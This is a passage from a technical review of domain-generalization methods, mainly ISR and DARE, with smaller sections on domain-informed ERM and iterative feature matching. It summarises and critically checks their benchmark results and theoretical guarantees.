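For the real datasets, Wang and colleagues trained networks with ERM, with reweighted examples, and with GroupDRO. They used Sagawa and colleagues' published code and settings, with a ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the text. For each combination of method and dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and kept each network's version from the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. They then replaced each network's last layer with an ISR classifier.

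Each dataset has two environments, so ISR-Mean can find only one direction. This direction is the difference between two mean feature vectors, such as those of one kind of bird on water and on land.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The worst-group figures include the standard deviation over the ten seeds.

| Dataset | Features from | Worst group, original | Worst group, ISR-Mean | Worst group, ISR-Cov | Average, original | Average, ISR-Mean | Average, ISR-Cov |
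|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9 ± 5.4 | 76.1 ± 1.1 | 82.5 ± 0.6 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 90.5 |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 87.7 ± 0.5 | 88.0 ± 0.4 | 88.7 ± 0.6 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8 ± 0.5 | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 91.0 ± 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 55.4 ± 6.1 | 79.7 ± 5.0 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 90.1 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 84.4 ± 1.7 | 90.1 ± 0.5 | 88.8 ± 0.6 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
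| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2 ± 1.7 | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 90.4 ± 0.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0 ± 1.7 | 72.6 ± 1.1 | 74.2 ± 2.6 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 64.7 ± 0.3 | 67.9 ± 0.2 | 66.3 ± 2.5 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4 ± 0.9 | 79.0 ± 1.0 | 78.9 ± 0.8 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

The large gains are all on ERM features, where ISR-Cov raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points on Waterbirds, 33 on CelebA and 8 on MultiNLI. On features from the other two training methods, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.6, and on GroupDRO features it never exceeded 2.7. This fits the finding of Izmailov and colleagues that GroupDRO's benefit comes mostly from its last layer, since ISR has little to correct when the last layer is already close to optimal.

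The table has no row for refitting the last layer on the same training data without removing any directions, so the gains combine the effects of refitting and ISR. Refitting alone probably contributes little, since Hill and colleagues found that it helps only when the new data have better group balance than the old.

Wang and colleagues write that ISR can improve worst-group accuracy "across all dataset-algorithm choices". Worst-group accuracy rose in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but fell from 90.8% to 90.4% with ISR-Mean on GroupDRO features for Waterbirds. Their statement is true if it means that at least one of the two ISR algorithms helped in each row of the table. In the introduction, they make the stronger claim that ISR-Mean consistently helps, even on GroupDRO models, which the Waterbirds result contradicts. In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, they use the even stronger word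 "persistently".

The drop is smaller than the variation between seeds, so it is no evidence that ISR-Mean does harm. But the gains on GroupDRO features for Waterbirds and MultiNLI are just as small. Each ISR classifier uses the same ten networks as the classifier it replaced, so the difference for each seed would show more clearly whether ISR-Mean helps, but the paper reports only standard deviations across seeds.

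A second claim is that average accuracy stays about the same. This holds for most of the table but fails on CelebA with ERM features, where ISR-Cov made its largest worst-group gain but lowered the average from 95.1% to 90.1%. DFR also lowered the average on CelebA, by about four points. Blond men are so rare in the data that small losses in the larger groups affect the average more than a large gain for blond men does.

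On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.5%. Wang and colleagues seem to have averaged over the balanced test set without the weighting that gave Sagawa and colleagues a much higher ERM average. On a balanced test set, improving accuracy on the worst groups also raises the average.

ISR-Cov reduced the standard deviation of ERM's worst-group score across seeds from 5.4 to 0.6 points on Waterbirds, but doubled it to 5.0 points on CelebA. A single CelebA run could therefore land well below the 79.7% in the table.

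The 2023 extension reprints these results and repeats both claims. All the ISR scores in this section come from the team that proposed the method, and no independent replication appears to exist as of October 2026.

### What the team tuned

The theorems assume that the user knows the number of spurious dimensions, d_s, which nobody knows for real features. For ISR-Mean, Wang and colleagues set d_s = 1 on all three datasets, because the method can identify at most one direction from two environments. For ISR-Cov, they treated d_s as a hyperparameter. Part of ISR-Cov's advantage over ISR-Mean on ERM features may therefore come from tuning d_s and being able to remove more than one direction.

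They do not state which validation data they used to choose d_s, and refer readers to their code for details. If they searched for the best d_s on the balanced Waterbirds validation set, they used the kind of data that the guarantee is supposed to make unnecessary. The networks that produce the features already depend on such data, because the team chose the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy, even for ERM.

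The experiments differ from the algorithms in the theorems in two more ways. The first is a preliminary PCA on the features. The training features lie approximately in a subspace with far fewer than their 2,048 dimensions, and reducing the dimension avoids numerical trouble and makes the covariances easier to estimate. However, standard PCA keeps the directions with the most overall variance, so this step could remove an invariant feature with little variance.

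The second change is that the team scaled the spurious directions down instead of deleting them. Scaling is equivalent to deletion only when the scaling factor is zero, though they describe the two as equivalent. If the factor is 0.1, a linear classifier can recover its old predictions exactly by multiplying its weights on those directions by ten. Only a penalty on large weights keeps it from doing so. Wang and colleagues fitted the classifier with the logistic regression in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, which applies such a penalty by default. The new classifier therefore relies less on the spurious directions, by an amount that depends on the scaling factor and the strength of the penalty. The theorem, however, concerns a classifier that cannot use them at all.

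In some cases the team skipped the refit and applied the network's original classifier to the rescaled features, which they found also worked well. Because the classifier's weights stay fixed, shrinking a direction reduces its influence on the prediction by the same factor.

### Fewer labels, and features from CLIP

ISR needs an environment label for each example it uses to estimate means or covariances. The final fit needs only class labels, so environment labels for part of the training set may be enough. Wang and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by hiding the environment labels of a random subset of the training images. They repeated the random draw ten times for each of the ten ERM networks.

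ISR-Mean reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4% with 10% of the labels and 76.1% with all of them, compared with 62.9% for the original classifier. ISR-Cov reached 80.9% with 50% of the labels and 82.5% with all of them. ISR-Mean's small loss is surprising, because a random tenth of the training set contains only about six waterbirds on land. But ISR-Mean needs to estimate only one direction, and the two backgrounds may shift the features strongly enough that a rough estimate is sufficient.

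These runs reused the hyperparameters from the experiment with full labels and still used group labels in the validation set to choose the stopping epoch. Someone who really had labels for only a tenth of the images would also have less information for tuning, and might do worse.

Wang and colleagues also applied ISR to a network they had not fine-tuned. They used CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions and whose features often hold up well when the data change. They took features from its ViT-B/32 version, a vision transformer, and fitted last layers to them on Waterbirds. The baseline is linear probing, which trains an ordinary classifier on the same features, so this experiment has the control that the main table lacks.

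| Last layer fitted with | Measure | Linear probing | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Worst group | 53.0 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| ERM | Average | 76.4 | 90.3 | 76.8 |
| Reweighting | Worst group | 82.5 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| Reweighting | Average | 87.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |

On CLIP's features, ISR-Mean gained almost 19 points over linear probing with ERM and ISR-Cov gained fewer than 3, the reverse of their ranking on ResNet-50 features. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the background mainly moves the class means in CLIP's features and hardly changes the covariances, so ISR-Cov has little to detect. The algorithm with the better guarantee for two environments did much worse here, so a user cannot choose between them by their environment complexity.

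Reweighting alone, at 82.5%, also did better than ISR-Mean without it.

### More classes and more environments

ISR-Mean uses the examples of one class and ignores the others. *Invariant Feature Subspace Recovery for Multi-Class Classification* (Balasubramaniam, Wang and Zhao, 2022) presented a multi-class version at a NeurIPS workshop, and the 2023 extension develops it in full. ISR-Multiclass runs PCA on the environment means of each class separately, which gives up to E − 1 directions per class. It stacks the directions from all classes, extracts the d_s strongest common ones by singular value decomposition, and fits a classifier in the space orthogonal to them. On artificial data with five spurious dimensions, it reached the best possible error with about three environments for three classes and two environments for more than five classes, in line with the theorem.

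Wang and colleagues then tested ISR on Multi-Class Colored MNIST, which has ten handwritten digits and ten colours. In training, each digit mostly appears in its own colour, while in the test set the colours are random. Each of the 100 combinations of digit and colour is a group. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after ISR, over five trials. Two of the underlying training methods add an information-bottleneck (IB) penalty, which discourages features that vary more than the task requires.

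| Features from | Average, before | Average, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Ten worst groups, before | Ten worst groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.2 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 21.9 ± 13.4 | 2.4 | 39.6 |
| IB-ERM | 70.6 | 81.4 | 0.9 | 27.4 ± 11.4 | 10.1 | 42.6 |
| IRM | 73.9 | 82.0 | 8.3 | 34.3 ± 9.3 | 25.7 | 45.4 |
| IB-IRM | 77.8 | 83.0 | 9.7 | 32.3 ± 6.7 | 32.1 | 49.2 |

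The improvement is large and appears in every row, even where the network had already trained with IRM on the same colour labels. The worst-group scores are unstable, however. Most of the variation must come from differences between the trained networks or between the subspaces that ISR found in them. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the small size of the groups, about 300 images each, but sampling error for a group of that size at 22% accuracy is only about 2.4 points, and the standard deviation is 13.4. The average over the ten worst groups is steadier, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points for ERM.

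After ISR, average accuracy was still 16 to 21 points below the oracle's 99.0%. A lack of environments is unlikely to be the cause, because with ten colours as environments and ten digits as classes, the method can recover up to 90 spurious directions, compared with one for ISR-Mean on Waterbirds. The features may have lost part of the digit's shape, or colour and shape may interact in ways that no linear projection can separate. The minority groups are also small in training, which makes their means noisy. The experiment does not show which of these explain the gap.

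The team chose the underlying networks by their performance on held-out data from the training environments, where colour still predicts the digit. This rule is stricter than the one for Waterbirds, where the validation data resemble the test data.

### Predicting numbers instead of classes

The 2023 extension also adapts ISR to regression, where the target is continuous. There are no classes to condition on, so ISR-Regression averages the features of all examples in each environment and finds the directions in which these means differ. On artificial data it matched the oracle with d_s + 1 environments, though less closely when there were at least as many spurious features as invariant ones. It also had lower error than ERM and IRM when there were fewer environments than the guarantee requires.

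The gains were small on more realistic data. In Rotated Colored Fashion MNIST, the task is to predict how far a picture of a garment has been rotated. Pictures with larger angles tend to be redder in the training set but not in the test set. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 and binned the pictures by redness to form environments. They tuned the number of spurious dimensions and the scaling on a validation set. For ERM features, ISR reduced the error on the worst bin from 0.291 to 0.270, about a sixth of the way to the oracle's 0.164. For IRM features, the average error did not change.

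The Law School dataset covers people who took the bar exam, with undergraduate grade average as the target and gender as the environment. The team resampled the training data so that high grades were more common for one gender, and removed this difference from the test data. They used PCA to reduce a small network's 30 features to ten, and here set the spurious directions to exactly zero. ISR raised the share of variance explained in the worst group from 0.163 to 0.193 for ERM features and from 0.172 to 0.193 for GroupDRO features. The oracle reached 0.299. The gain was larger for reweighted features, from 0.173 to 0.212, but it is hard to distinguish from noise because the standard deviation was 0.051.

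ISR-Regression assumes that the invariant features, which determine the target, have the same distribution in every environment. This implies that the target does too, but in both regression datasets its distribution varies. The redder bins contain larger angles by construction, and one gender has more high grades. The overall feature means therefore differ between environments partly because the targets differ, so ISR can remove directions that help predict the target. In classification, comparing examples of the same class avoids this problem.

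## Adjusting each domain's features before fitting one classifier

ISR suppresses the directions in which features vary between environments. Domain-adjusted regression (DARE), which Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead tries to undo that variation so that one linear classifier can fit every domain and still use most of those directions.

### Whitening, one classifier and a constraint

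DARE works in five steps:

1. Fine-tune a network with ERM on the training domains, freeze it, and extract the features x.
2. In each training domain e, compute the mean μ_e and the covariance Σ_e of the features, over all classes together.
3. Multiply the domain's features by Σ_e^(−1/2). This is called whitening. It gives every direction a variance of one and removes correlations between features.
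4. Fit one logistic classifier to the whitened features of all domains, under the constraint that each domain's mean gets the same probability for every class.
5. For an image from an unseen domain, whiten with the average of the training domains' whitening matrices and apply the classifier.

With k classes and a weight matrix β that has one column per class, the objective is

minimize over β: Σ_e E_e[ℓ(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)x, y)], subject to softmax(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)μ_e) = (1/k, …, 1/k) for every training domain e,

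where ℓ is the logistic loss and softmax turns the k class scores into probabilities. The sum is the ordinary training loss on the adjusted features.

The constraint is needed because whitening normally includes subtracting the domain's mean, which is unknown for an unseen domain. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so if a domain's mean gives every class the same score, subtracting it changes no prediction. DARE enforces this condition in the training domains and relies on it roughly holding in the test domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried estimating the test mean from the training domains, but accuracy was much lower because the means differ too much between domains.

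In practice they replace the constraint with a penalty and minimize

(1/E) Σ_e [ (1/n_e) Σ_i ℓ(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)x_i, y_i) + λ ℓ(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)μ_e, uniform) ],

where E is the number of training domains and n_e the number of images in domain e. This is a convex problem, unlike IRM's. The factor 1/n_e gives each domain the same total weight whatever its size, so DARE has domain reweighting built in.

A ResNet-50's 2,048 features often outnumber the images in a domain, so the sample covariance may have no inverse. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore mixed it with the identity matrix, giving the identity a weight of 10%, or 1% on the much larger DomainNet. This makes the whitening partial. With a weight of 10%, a direction with almost no variance is multiplied by about three instead of by a much larger factor.

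### Realigning a feature instead of deleting it

The theory behind DARE uses a different model from the one behind IRM and ISR. Each example has latent features ε = ε₀ + b_e, where ε₀ has mean zero and b_e is the domain's mean. The log-odds of the label are β*·ε, with the same β* in every domain. The learner observes x = A_e ε, where the matrix A_e, like b_e, can differ between domains.

Suppose two independent latent features, ε₁ and ε₂, have mean zero and variance one, and the log-odds are ε₁ + ε₂. The learner sees ε₁ unchanged in every domain, but sees ε₂ unchanged in one training domain and doubled in the other. The best coefficient for the second observed feature is 1 in the first domain and ½ in the second, so a method that requires invariance discards that feature. DARE instead divides it by its standard deviation in each domain, which makes the best coefficient 1 in both.

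In a test domain that multiplies ε₂ by s, the averaged whitening multiplies the observed feature by ¾, the mean of 1 and ½. If s is 1.5, DARE predicts log-odds of ε₁ + 1.125ε₂, with a mean squared error of 0.016, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses only ε₁. If s is 4, DARE predicts ε₁ + 3ε₂ and its error is 4, so deleting the feature would be better. The two predictors have equal error at s = 2⅔.

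DARE does delete some directions, because its constraint stops the classifier from using any direction along which a whitened domain mean lies. For the regression form of DARE, the exact solution is Π̂β*, where Π̂ is the projection that removes the directions of the b_e. With three training domains, DARE removes at most three of the 2,048 directions and realigns the rest.

DARE averages each domain's features over all classes, whereas ISR compares examples of the same class. In a domain with many dogs, the mean is closer to the features of dogs, but the classifier must still give every class the same probability at that mean. DARE can then lose information about the label, much as ISR-Regression does when the distribution of the target varies between environments.

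Whitening also can't undo a rotation applied to the latent features before a domain stretches them, because the covariance matrix shows only how far the domain stretches the features and along which observed axes. If one domain swapped ε₁ and ε₂, both domains could have the same covariance but need different classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all the matrices A_e have the same right singular vectors.

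### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem concerns an adversary who sees the classifier and the averaged whitening matrix, written Σ̄^(−1/2), and then chooses a test domain that makes the squared error of the predicted log-odds as large as possible. Let Δ = Σ_test^(1/2) Σ̄^(−1/2) − I, which is zero when the averaged whitening is exactly right for the test domain. The adversary faces three restrictions:

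- The test mean b has length at most ρ.
- Errors in the whitening mix the retained directions with the deleted ones only to a limited extent: ‖(I − Π̂)ΔΠ̂β̂‖ ≤ B‖Π̂β*‖ for some constant B, where β̂ is the fitted classifier.
- In the retained directions, the true coefficients still do better than predicting log-odds of zero for everything, which amounts to ‖ΔΠ̂β*‖ < ‖Π̂β*‖.

In the example above, the last restriction excludes values of s above about 3.2. The adversary can do anything in the deleted directions. B is zero if all domains share an invariant subspace. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a second case, in which the domains differ in variance along a common set of axes. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) trains a network end to end based on a similar assumption.

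Under these restrictions, DARE's worst-case error is

(1 + ρ²)(‖β*‖² + 2B‖Π̂β*‖‖(I − Π̂)β*‖),

and the theorem states that no other linear predictor has a lower one. This promises less than it seems to. A predictor that gives log-odds of zero for every image, in other words an even guess, has a worst-case error of (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖². That equals DARE's when B is zero, and it is lower when B is positive and β* has components in both the retained and the deleted directions. The claim of minimax optimality therefore holds as a tie for B = 0 and appears to fail for B > 0. The proof treats the term containing B as a constant, but for the zero predictor that term vanishes. DARE's advantage over guessing lies in test domains less hostile than the worst one, and a worst-case theorem doesn't measure it.

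A second theorem, for the regression form of DARE, gives its environment complexity, the number of training environments it needs. The theorem assumes that an invariant subspace exists and that the training environments' means are drawn from a Gaussian whose covariance Σ_b covers every direction outside that subspace. Once the number of environments E reaches the rank of Σ_b, DARE recovers the best invariant predictor exactly, with probability one. DARE needs one environment fewer than ISR-Mean because it measures each mean from a fixed origin, so E environments reveal E directions. ISR-Mean compares the means with one another, which reveals only E − 1.

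Below the rank, the result depends on the effective rank r = trace(Σ_b)/‖Σ_b‖, which is small when most of the variation lies in a few directions. If E is at least r, the excess risk is, with high probability, at most of order

(‖Σ_b‖/ξ)·√(r/E),

plus a term for the confidence level. Here ξ is the smallest gap between consecutive eigenvalues of Σ_b. Rosenfeld and colleagues present this bound as the first guarantee of its kind below the threshold.

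However, the factor in front of the square root makes the bound very loose. If Σ_b has rank m, the m gaps between consecutive eigenvalues, from the largest down to zero, add up to ‖Σ_b‖, so ξ is at most ‖Σ_b‖/m. For any E below m, the bound therefore stays above √m, up to constants. An earlier step of the proof already limits the excess risk to a constant, so the theorem gives a rate but little information about the actual error of a method with three training domains.

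DARE also has a version that uses unlabelled images from the test domain at prediction time. It drops the constraint and whitens with the test domain's own covariance, without retraining. Its guarantee requires on the order of the number of features squared in images, about four million for a ResNet-50. In experiments, this version did not outperform methods designed for unlabelled test data, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that it may have had too few images.

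### Five linear classifiers on the same features

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared five linear classifiers on frozen ERM features in three trials. In each trial, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with each of five random hyperparameter settings, kept the version with the best validation accuracy in the training domains, and fitted all five classifiers to its features. This search is smaller than DomainBed's standard one, so the scores are not comparable with published DomainBed results. Reweighted ERM gives each training domain equal weight.

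The table shows mean accuracy in percent on the held-out domain.

| Dataset | Held-out domain | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | Art | 61.4 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| OfficeHome | Clip art | 52.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| OfficeHome | Product pictures | 74.6 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| OfficeHome | Everyday photographs | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
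| PACS | Art paintings | 84.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 85.6 |
| PACS | Cartoons | 79.5 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| PACS | Photographs | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| PACS | Sketches | 74.9 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| VLCS | Caltech101 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| VLCS | SUN09 | 71.9 | 73.4 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| VLCS | VOC2007 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
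| DomainNet | Clip art | 57.6 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 57.8 | 61.7 |
| DomainNet | Infographics | 17.9 | 19.1 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| DomainNet | Paintings | 44.7 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 45.3 | 47.4 |
| DomainNet | Quick drawings | 12.6 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| DomainNet | Photographs | 59.0 | 61.8 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| DomainNet | Sketches | 48.6 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 47.9 | 51.4 |

DARE's clearest success was on OfficeHome, where it scored highest in all four domains and beat ERM by 2.9 to 3.4 points. Across all four datasets, it beat ERM in 15 of the 18 domains. On LabelMe, however, it was 3.6 points below ERM and last of the five methods, despite the abstract's claim of consistently equal or better performance. In paired tests at a lenient significance level of 0.1, DARE was the best method in eight domains and ERM in one, LabelMe.

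DARE also weights the domains equally, so reweighted ERM is a better baseline than plain ERM for judging the whitening and the constraint. Compared with reweighted ERM, DARE's average accuracy was 2.2 points higher on OfficeHome, about 0.9 higher on PACS and 0.4 higher on DomainNet, but 0.4 lower on VLCS. On DomainNet, reweighting alone accounted for 1.9 points of DARE's 2.3-point gain over plain ERM. OfficeHome is the only one of these datasets with good evidence that the adjustment itself adds much.

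Reweighting explains even more of IRM's gain. On DomainNet's clip art, IRM scored 60.9% and ERM scored 57.6%, but reweighted ERM scored 61.0%. IRM's accuracy also tended to fall as Rosenfeld and colleagues increased the strength of its penalty. They conclude that IRM's benefit in this experiment comes mainly from weighting the domains equally, and hardly at all from the invariance its theorem is about.

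IRM and GroupDRO nevertheless did better here than in earlier tests that trained the whole network, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found them 5 to 10 points behind ERM on some DomainNet domains. When applied to a whole network, the two methods may learn worse features or be harder to optimize.

### Which parts of DARE matter

Removing either the whitening or the constraint (by setting λ to zero) lowered accuracy in almost all cases. Accuracy was practically constant for λ of 1 or more, so λ needs little tuning. This helps in domain generalization, where there is no test-domain data to tune on.

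The averaged whitening matrix is an estimate of the matrix for an unseen domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared it with the matrix computed from the test domain's own images, and divided the squared size of the difference by the squared size of the test domain's matrix. This relative error was 0.019 to 0.040 on OfficeHome and 0.029 to 0.094 on VLCS. On PACS, it was at most 0.052 for three domains but 0.217 for sketches.

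Part of this agreement probably comes from mixing each covariance with the identity matrix. The directions with the least variance contribute most to the size of a whitening matrix, and in those directions the identity term largely determines the value in every domain. The error is also a poor predictor of where DARE helps. DARE beat ERM by 1.8 points on sketches, where the error was largest, but lost 3.6 points on LabelMe, where the error was only 0.039.

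The team also checked whether whitening makes the same classifier suit different domains. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each domain and measured the cosine similarity between the classifiers' weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The ranges below cover the different choices of held-out domain.

| Dataset | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
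| OfficeHome | 0.59–0.69 | 0.64–0.71 |
| PACS | 0.78–0.86 | 0.90–0.91 |
| VLCS | 0.20–0.44 | 0.59–0.72 |

The domains' classifiers became more similar in every case, as the theory predicts. But similarity rose most on VLCS, where DARE did not improve average accuracy, and least on OfficeHome, where accuracy improved most. Greater similarity is therefore not enough to make a classifier work in a new domain.

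Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, tested a much simpler adjustment. They trained whole networks that divide each training domain's features by one learned number and leave test features unscaled. Across PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, average accuracy with a separate number for each domain was within a point of that with a single shared number. Plain ERM scored higher than the full method on all four datasets, by 1.6 points on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. The result shows that domain-specific scaling alone doesn't automatically improve accuracy, but it doesn't count against DARE, because a single number can't realign individual directions as a covariance matrix can.

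### Adding a description of the domain

DARE's published results use a ResNet-50. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) test a related idea on the frozen features of newer models: CLIP, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are vision models trained without labels. Their domain-informed ERM gives the classifier some information m about the domain along with the image features x.

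For PACS, m is a short text such as "an oil painting" or "a colorful cartoon", which a language model converts into a vector. The method appends this vector to the image features and fits a logistic regression on three domains. At test time it also needs a description of the unseen domain, such as "a pencil sketch", so someone has to know what kind of images to expect, whereas DARE needs no information about the test domain. Unlabelled test images could also supply m. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) uses frozen features of a diffusion model, an image generator, to capture domain information without domain labels.

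The class scores of this linear classifier are Wx + Vm + c. The description m is the same for every image in a domain, so it only adds a constant to each class's score. It can correct a bias toward certain classes in a domain, but it can't rescale or realign features as whitening does.

Zhu and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that such a correction can still matter. In one domain x lies between 0 and 2 and the classes meet at 1, while in the other x lies between 4 and 6 and the classes meet at 5. A linear classifier without m has a single threshold, so it misclassifies half of one domain. With m, it can use a different threshold in each domain and classify everything correctly.

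A more flexible classifier could solve this example without m, because x already reveals the domain. It would be what Zhu and colleagues call a universal Bayes classifier, a single function of the input that is optimal in every domain. They prove that when one exists, domain information can't lower the best achievable error among all classifiers. It can help only when the type of classifier is restricted, and the gain vanishes as the restriction loosens. They consider PACS such a case, since a drawing of a dog and a photograph of one have the same label.

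The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the nine models they tested on PACS. "Pooled" is ordinary ERM on the image features alone.

| Features | Classifier | Sketches | Photographs | Art paintings | Cartoons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Pooled | 86.97 | 99.58 | 95.90 | 97.48 | 94.98 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Domain-informed | 88.06 | 99.64 | 96.29 | 97.48 | 95.37 |
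| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pooled | 95.42 | 99.94 | 99.22 | 99.79 | 98.59 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Domain-informed | 95.32 | 99.94 | 99.32 | 99.79 | 98.59 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | Pooled | 79.82 | 85.81 | 93.55 | 91.34 | 87.63 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | Domain-informed | 80.45 | 90.00 | 94.09 | 91.60 | 89.04 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Pooled | 92.29 | 96.41 | 98.14 | 97.48 | 96.08 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Domain-informed | 92.42 | 97.37 | 98.10 | 97.48 | 96.34 |
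| DINOv3 ViT-S/16 | Pooled | 85.14 | 94.25 | 94.34 | 92.92 | 91.67 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S/16 | Domain-informed | 86.51 | 97.49 | 96.04 | 93.34 | 93.3 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | Pooled | 93.61 | 79.58 | 94.58 | 97.53 | 91.33 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | Domain-informed | 93.36 | 90.78 | 94.82 | 97.14 | 94.03 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | Pooled | 96.18 | 92.28 | 94.04 | 99.10 | 95.40 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | Domain-informed | 95.80 | 95.75 | 94.14 | 99.10 | 96.20 |

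The other two models, CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14, gained 0.09 and 0.35 points on average.

For CLIP and DINOv2, the gains shrink as the models get larger, as Zhu and colleagues expect. The decline isn't steady for DINOv3, where the average rises by about 1.7 points for the small model, 2.7 for the medium one and 0.8 for the large one. Their main table omits the medium model, so the gains appear to shrink steadily.

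Most of the gain on DINO features comes from photographs. With the medium DINOv3 model, accuracy on photographs rises by 11.2 points, while accuracy on each of the other three domains changes by less than half a point. Photographs should be easy for a model of this kind, so the pooled classifier's 79.58% accuracy on them suggests that its class scores were badly offset in that domain. An added constant can fix this kind of error. The experiment has no control with a wrong or meaningless description, so it doesn't show whether the wording matters.

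With the large CLIP model, pooled ERM already reaches 98.59%, which leaves almost no room for improvement and matches the best published result that Zhu and colleagues cite. They did not test DARE on any of these features, so its advantage on a ResNet-50 may or may not carry over.

Domain information can matter far more when the correct label itself depends on the domain, which Zhu and colleagues call posterior drift. In one of their datasets, each domain is a person rating the sentiment of sentences, and raters often disagree. Adding the rater's demographic profile raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT model from 49.1% to 90.5%. On frozen features from a sentiment model, adding the profile raised a linear classifier's accuracy only from 45.85% to 46.42%, but raised a small neural network's from 55.07% to 78.45%. The linear classifier gains little because it can use the profile only to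 shift each class's score by the same amount for every sentence.

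## Feature matching, calibration and information-bottleneck methods

Researchers have tested ISR and DARE on frozen features from pretrained networks. Iterative feature matching (IFM), multi-domain calibration and the information-bottleneck methods are supported by theorems for similar linear models, but they have mostly been tested on artificial data or in networks trained end to end.

### Matching covariances in rounds

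IFM, as Chen and colleagues define it, has five steps:

1. Divide the training environments into disjoint groups.
2. In one group, find the largest set of orthogonal directions such that the projected examples of each class have the same covariance in every environment of the group.
3. Project the data of the next group onto these directions and repeat the search inside the smaller space.
4. Stop when the number of dimensions has fallen to the number of invariant features, which the user must know.
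5. Fit a linear classifier to the projected data of all environments by ERM.

One round is usually not enough, because changes in different spurious features can cancel out. Suppose two uncorrelated spurious features have the same means in both environments of a group, but variances of 1 and 4 in one environment and 4 and 1 in the other. Neither feature matches on its own, but their sum has variance 5 in both environments, so it passes. (ISR-Cov would remove both features, because it compares the full covariance matrices rather than their projections.) In general, a projection can combine a direction whose variance rises between two environments with one whose variance falls, so up to half of the spurious dimensions can survive a round with two environments.

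The next group of environments shows that the sum is spurious if its variance differs there. An adversary who controlled all the covariances could avoid this by keeping the sum's variance constant everywhere. The theorem rules out such an adversary by assuming that each environment's covariance includes a random part, G_e G_eᵀ, where the entries of G_e are independent standard normal draws. The directions kept so far depend only on earlier groups, so if many of them are spurious, they are very unlikely to match in a fresh group. A lemma in the proof shows that directions spanning k spurious dimensions cannot all match across about d_s/k environments, up to logarithmic factors. A few environments are therefore enough to halve the spurious dimensions, and ten halvings reduce 1,024 dimensions to one. By a rough count of equations and unknowns, matching all environments at once would require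 more than d/r environments, where d is the total number of dimensions and r is the number of invariant ones.

The stated total of order log d_s environments is slightly optimistic, because in the detailed lemmas the number of environments per round also grows with log d_s in the later rounds. The proven total is closer to (log d_s)². Each round needs its own group of at least two environments, so the three training domains of PACS allow only one round.

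### Does the theorem explain distribution matching in practice?

The paper contains two experiments, and neither uses a standard benchmark or a pretrained network. One uses Gaussian data that fit the paper's assumptions, with 3 invariant features, 32 spurious ones and 1,000 examples in each of 3 to 15 environments. For a given number of environments, IFM had the highest test accuracy, ahead of ERM, IRM and CORAL. CORAL (correlation alignment), a widely used method, penalizes differences between environments in feature means and covariances during training.

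The other experiment adds a row of 28 noise pixels to images of handwritten digits. In the 12 training environments, the noise depends on the digit, and the covariance of the noise differs between environments. In the test environments, the noise is unrelated to the digit. Chen and colleagues did not run IFM on these images because its matching stage would fail to extract features that predict the digit. They instead compared versions of CORAL and found that matching at several layers of the network gave higher accuracy than matching only at the last one. Accuracy improved only when the layers became narrower, and matching three layers of 24 units each brought no significant improvement.

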